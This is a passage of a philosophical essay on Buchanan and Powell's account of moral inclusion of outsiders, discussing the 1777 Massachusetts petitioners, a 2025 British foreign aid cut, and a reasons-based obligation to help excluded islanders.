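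*Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* (2021), an article about a later book by Buchanan, argues that the exercise of moral reasoning cannot be a luxury good. Some people have reasoned well without luxury, such as the group of black petitioners who told the Massachusetts legislature in 1777 that enslaved people had a natural right to freedom. Buchanan and Powell are describing what is likely to become widespread, so this example does not refute them, but it suggests that people who suffer exclusion may not need safety to see what is wrong with it.

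Buchanan and Powell add that people may lose their concern for outsiders if the harsh conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that they have. In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for more defence, mainly because of the threat from Russia. The cut roughly fits the theory, except that most of the people who stood to lose aid had nothing to do with the threat. But we would also expect it of any government with a limited budget. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to find out whether fear of one foreign country makes voters care less about people in other countries.

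If Buchanan and Powell are right, the mainlanders are well placed to care about the islanders, but being able to provide the cure does not mean that they owe it. For the obligation, Buchanan turns to a moral claim. In a summary of his later book, he describes morality as largely a matter of giving and taking reasons among equals, and says that tribalism treats outsiders as incapable of reasoning. The islanders can reason, and they can ask the mainlanders, without weapons, why they will not help. A mainlander who hears the question and thinks it needs no answer is in much the same position as the knave who hears Korsgaard's stranger shouting at him to stop.
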